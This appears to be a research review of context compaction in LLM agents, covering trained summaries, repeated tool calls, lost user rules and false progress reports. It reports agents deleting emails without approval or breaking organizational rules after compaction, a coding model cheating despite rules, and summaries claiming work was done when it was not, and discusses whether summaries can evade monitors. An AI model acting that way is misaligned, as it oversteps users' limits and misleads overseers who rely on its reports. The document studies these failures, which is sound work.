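Li and colleagues tracked summary length while training GLM-4.5-Air. The summaries became longer and more detailed when training included their tokens, and shorter when the agent wrote summaries but training skipped those tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that the reward teaches the model to keep details it will need, where it might otherwise record only its general progress.

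However, the agent's reasoning per turn also grew longer during training when its summaries were trained, and shorter when they were not. Some of the summaries' extra length may therefore reflect a general drift towards longer output.

The length of Cursor's trained summaries, about 1,000 tokens, doesn't necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' result. Li and colleagues compared a model's summaries with its own earlier ones, while Cassano and Rush compared Composer's summaries with the output of a much longer prompt. Cassano and Rush don't say whether Composer's summaries grew or shrank during training, so the summaries could have started at 500 tokens and doubled.

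The prompts and rewards differ too. CompactionRL uses a prompt for a "detailed summary" that covers every user message in the summarized part, while Cursor's prompt is minimal. Only Composer's reward includes a penalty for effort. No experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

### Are trained summaries more accurate?

Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries by two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, one trained with CompactionRL and one trained with ordinary PPO that compacted its history only in the test. Claude read each summary along with the work before and after it, and gave scores from 0 to 5. The sample covered 79 SWE-bench Verified attempts in which at least one of the two agents had compacted.

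| What the judge scored | PPO without compaction | CompactionRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task requirements and constraints | 3.67 | 4.00 |
| Current state of the code and tests | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Past failures and their causes | 3.38 | 3.48 |
| Next steps | 3.14 | 3.43 |
| Usefulness for continuing | 3.05 | 3.15 |
| Average | 3.30 | 3.52 |

The average gain is 0.22 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.42, so it is probably real but small. The share of scores between 0 and 2 fell from 22.2 to 11.9 per cent, which suggests that training mainly prevented bad summaries. Usefulness improved by only 0.10 points, although the final reward should affect it most directly.

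On problems where both agents compacted their context, the CompactionRL agent solved 38.10 per cent and the other agent solved 28.57 per cent. These percentages could come from as few as 21 problems, with eight solved against six, so the difference may mean little.

This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training on the summaries, because the judge didn't grade the version of CompactionRL that used summaries during training but wasn't trained on their tokens. The judge also saw the work that came after the summaries, so a more capable agent could have made its own summaries look better, even though the judge was instructed to assess the summaries separately from that work.

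The weaker summaries had three recurring faults. Some gave the wrong cause for a failed test. Some recorded a temporary debugging change as the final solution. Others described the work as complete because the tests passed, even though the code still violated an explicit requirement.

In one example, the PPO agent wrote that a database failure was still happening, although a later test run had succeeded. After compaction it kept debugging the old problem and failed the task. The CompactionRL agent recorded which attempts to write a file had failed and how they had damaged it, then repaired the file and finished. Li and colleagues don't report how common each fault was.

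### Repeating finished work

An agent that loses track of its past actions may repeat them. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts a *loop* whenever an agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments and gets the same result.

On CodeGym, the collection of puzzles that SUPO also used, Qwen3-8B looped on 29.0 per cent of tasks when it had its full history. It looped on 57.3 per cent when it summarized its history every time the context passed 4,096 tokens, and on 64.7 per cent when the limit was 2,048 tokens. Three Gemini models also looped more often with summaries.

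Missing records explain part of the increase. Chen and colleagues took 300 compressed histories and had the agent choose its next action from each one twice, once with the record of its latest call and once with that record removed. The agent repeated the call 3.3 per cent of the time with the record and 48.8 per cent of the time without it.

But keeping a record was not enough to prevent loops over a whole task. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Loops occurred in 52.0 to 62.7 per cent of runs even when the summaries listed every past action or kept a ledger of what the agent had tried. Two other compression methods lowered the rate to about 46 per cent, well above the rate with the full history.

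DeLoop therefore trains the agent's choice of actions:

1. The agent works on training tasks with compaction.
2. A simple program finds each looping action by comparing tool calls and results.
3. The program pairs the looping action with the first later action in the same rollout that is different and doesn't loop.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the later action at the point where it looped.

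Because the repeated calls brought no new information, the agent could usually have taken the later action straight away. The method needs no task reward and can learn from failed attempts, but it discards loops that the agent never recovered from.

The training method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. If $x$ is the history before the loop, $y^-$ the looping action and $y^+$ the later one, then training minimizes

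$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.05. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the better action relative to the looping one. Both actions in the pair matter, since training that only imitated the better actions left the loop rate at 37.7 per cent.

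With the full method and 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B looped on only 6.1 per cent of tasks, but its success rate hardly changed, rising from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the share of tasks with looping fell from 38.5 to 12.9 per cent, and the success rate rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

Training also cut the smaller model's average from 15.00 steps per task to 4.67. Before training, runs with loops averaged 10.5 more steps than runs without them, which puts the average loop-free run at about nine steps, roughly twice the trained model's average. The model had evidently learned to finish sooner as well as to avoid repeats, and a shorter run has fewer chances to loop.

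An agent can also loop because it is stuck for other reasons. Runs with loops failed more often in all six Qwen3 and Gemini models that Chen and colleagues compared, but hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, a version of DeLoop with more varied training data cut the loop rate from 73.7 to 40.9 per cent, but the success rate fell from 7.0 to 5.8 per cent.

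In DeLoop, the same model wrote the summaries and chose the actions, but the summaries got no training signal of their own, so it is unclear how often agents loop after trained compaction. CompactionRL's agent made fewer tool calls than the version that skipped the summaries' tokens. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of less repeated exploration, but they didn't count loops.

### Lost instructions

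Users often attach rules to a task, such as a requirement to confirm before deleting anything. The agent can make progress without remembering such a rule, so a summary that mainly records progress can easily omit it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had an agent based on gpt-oss-120b review an inbox and suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until instructed. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After the harness compacted the history at 100,000 tokens and sent a scripted message such as "continue", the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions.

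Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions, and in 28 of the 75 where the rule was missing. Repeating the rule after compaction reduced sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

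Wang and colleagues inserted 15 constraints into long conversations and agent histories. The compactors they tested kept 17 per cent of them on average. Many of these constraints had little to do with the surrounding text, which may have made them easier to drop. But no compactor kept more than 28.6 per cent of 126 real constraints from GitHub issues either.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on requests that would break a rule given earlier in the session, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After compaction, the models broke the rules in 30 per cent of attempts. The rate rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organization, but by only 6 for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without being reminded.

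Chen also had some models work from summaries that other models had written. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in one of 15 attempts with its own summaries and in eight of 15 with DeepSeek's. The choice of summarizer seems to matter more here than the choice of agent. Cutting the limit for a summary from 300 words to 15 also raised the rate of violations, from 7 to 28 per cent.

Compacting the context does not lead an agent to violate the user's limits if the compacted context keeps those limits. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found no violations when the limits were kept, and violations in 87 per cent of cases when they were left out.

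None of these three studies trained a model to compact its context, although the developers of some of the commercial models may have done so. The closest evidence on a trained model may be a test of GPT-5.3-Codex in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026). That model is from the same line as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI trained to work across several context windows. The task had three rules against cheating. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out an average of 2.73 of them, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

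The first summary in a run lacked about 0.92 rules on average, and by the 30th this had grown to 2.65. But the cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started.

An outcome reward may do little to prevent such losses. Suppose a coding agent keeps a rule against editing a certain file with probability $q$, and its code passes the tests half the time whether or not it keeps the rule. The expected reward is

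$$0.5q + 0.5(1-q) = 0.5$$

This expected reward doesn't depend on $q$, so on average training neither strengthens nor weakens the tendency to keep the rule. If the forbidden edit makes passing easier, and agents without the rule succeed 60 per cent of the time, the expected reward becomes $0.6 - 0.1q$. It falls as $q$ rises, so training favours summaries that drop the rule.

By contrast, the reward favours keeping an instruction when breaking it makes the tests fail. This may be why CompactionRL's largest gain with the judge was for requirements and constraints, since many requirements in a bug report affect whether the fix passes the tests.

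A harness can also protect rules without any training. ReSum and SUPO keep the original task word for word, which preserves any rule in it but not one that the user adds later. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any constraints to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list kept more than 90 per cent of the inserted constraints. In Chen's tests, repeating the rule after every compaction brought violations back to zero. This added about 47 tokens.

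Another option is to train models directly to remember instructions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions in long rollouts, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. The paper doesn't mention compaction, so the problem may also have come from context length.

### False reports of progress

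A summary can also contain claims that the history doesn't support. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote on AppWorld tasks, following the open-source agent OpenClaw's prompt. Min and Chen checked whether each entry contained information from a tool result or the previous summary. Only 3.4 per cent of exact identifiers, such as names and numbers, had no such source, compared with 67.7 per cent of to-do items.

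Most of these to-do items were probably not false. A plan doesn't normally come from a tool result, and an entry that only restated the user's request also counted as unsupported. When Min and Chen checked a sample, 90.6 per cent of the unsupported entries were correct, compared with 92.2 per cent of the supported ones.

The wrong entries could still cause a run to fail. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent caused the failure by acting on a specific entry in the summary. In 15 of them, the entry had changed the meaning of the task. One user wanted a copy of the previous day's habit log, except that they hadn't meditated that day. The summary recorded this as a decision to leave meditation out, so the agent deleted the line instead of changing the answer to "no".

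False progress reports in the narrow sense were less common, accounting for at most nine of the 29 entries. Three contradicted a tool result, and the other six either repeated an earlier choice by the agent or presented a partial result as complete. All nine came from prompted compaction.

Min and Chen also tried deleting every entry that appeared to have no source. On AppWorld, this raised the share of tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved in all three runs from 64.3 to 73.2 per cent. Results in their other three tests improved by 2.1 to 7.1 points. The filter can't catch a wrong conclusion drawn from a real result, and it sometimes deletes something useful.

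*Slipstream* (2026) attributes roughly 90 per cent of compaction failures to omissions, which seems to conflict with Min and Chen's results. The conflict is partly a matter of definition, because leaving out half of an instruction can produce a false one. In one example from *Slipstream*, an agent had finished editing one file and had to leave another alone, but the instruction in its summary was to remove a function everywhere, and the code broke.

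*CompAct-Bench* (2026) tests compaction on tasks that an agent had already solved with its full history. When each of the four best models compacted that history, the agent failed on 31.5 to 40.5 per cent of the tasks. The errors included treating an open question as settled and reopening a resolved one. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) also examines whether compression makes it harder for an agent to tell what it has finished and whether it should stop.

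The judge did not score false claims of success separately, so the best available measure of them in trained compaction is its score for the current state of the code and tests.

### Can people still read and trust the summaries?

An outcome reward favours truthful summaries only where the truth helps the agent earn the reward. If an agent's summary wrongly says that the tests have passed and the agent then stops with broken code, it gets no reward, and training makes the false claim less likely. But if the agent makes the same claim without having run the tests and the code happens to be correct, training reinforces the false claim along with everything else in the rollout.

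A summary written in shorthand that people can't read would still earn full reward if the model could work from it. CompactionRL sets the KL penalty to zero, so its objective, unlike MemAgent's, has no term that keeps the model's writing close to its original style. Clipping limits each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change.

There is little direct evidence for or against these possibilities. Neither Li and colleagues nor Cassano and Rush report having people check trained summaries against the full history. In CompactionRL's analysis, a language model checked accuracy, but none of its five scores measured readability.

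The one full summary that Cassano and Rush published, from the Doom task, is easy enough for a programmer to follow. It has headings, full file paths and a warning that one of the agent's own changes could hide bugs. But this is a single example, chosen by the company that trained the model.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that compressing a model's written reasoning made it less informative to a monitor, and that further training could reverse the loss. This gives some reason to worry that summaries might also become harder to read during training. The paper's score combines how much of the reasoning the text covers with how easy the text is to follow, and a similar score could measure whether summaries have this problem.

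*When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) deals with unsupported policies in summaries that agents write for themselves. It cites a study of dishonest summaries, *Encouraging deception in compaction summaries*.

Overseers don't have to rely on the summary if the harness saves the full history. OpenAI's monitor for its long-running model, for example, reviews the whole session and can pause it. A misleading summary is a greater risk when a person or a monitor sees only the agent's current context.
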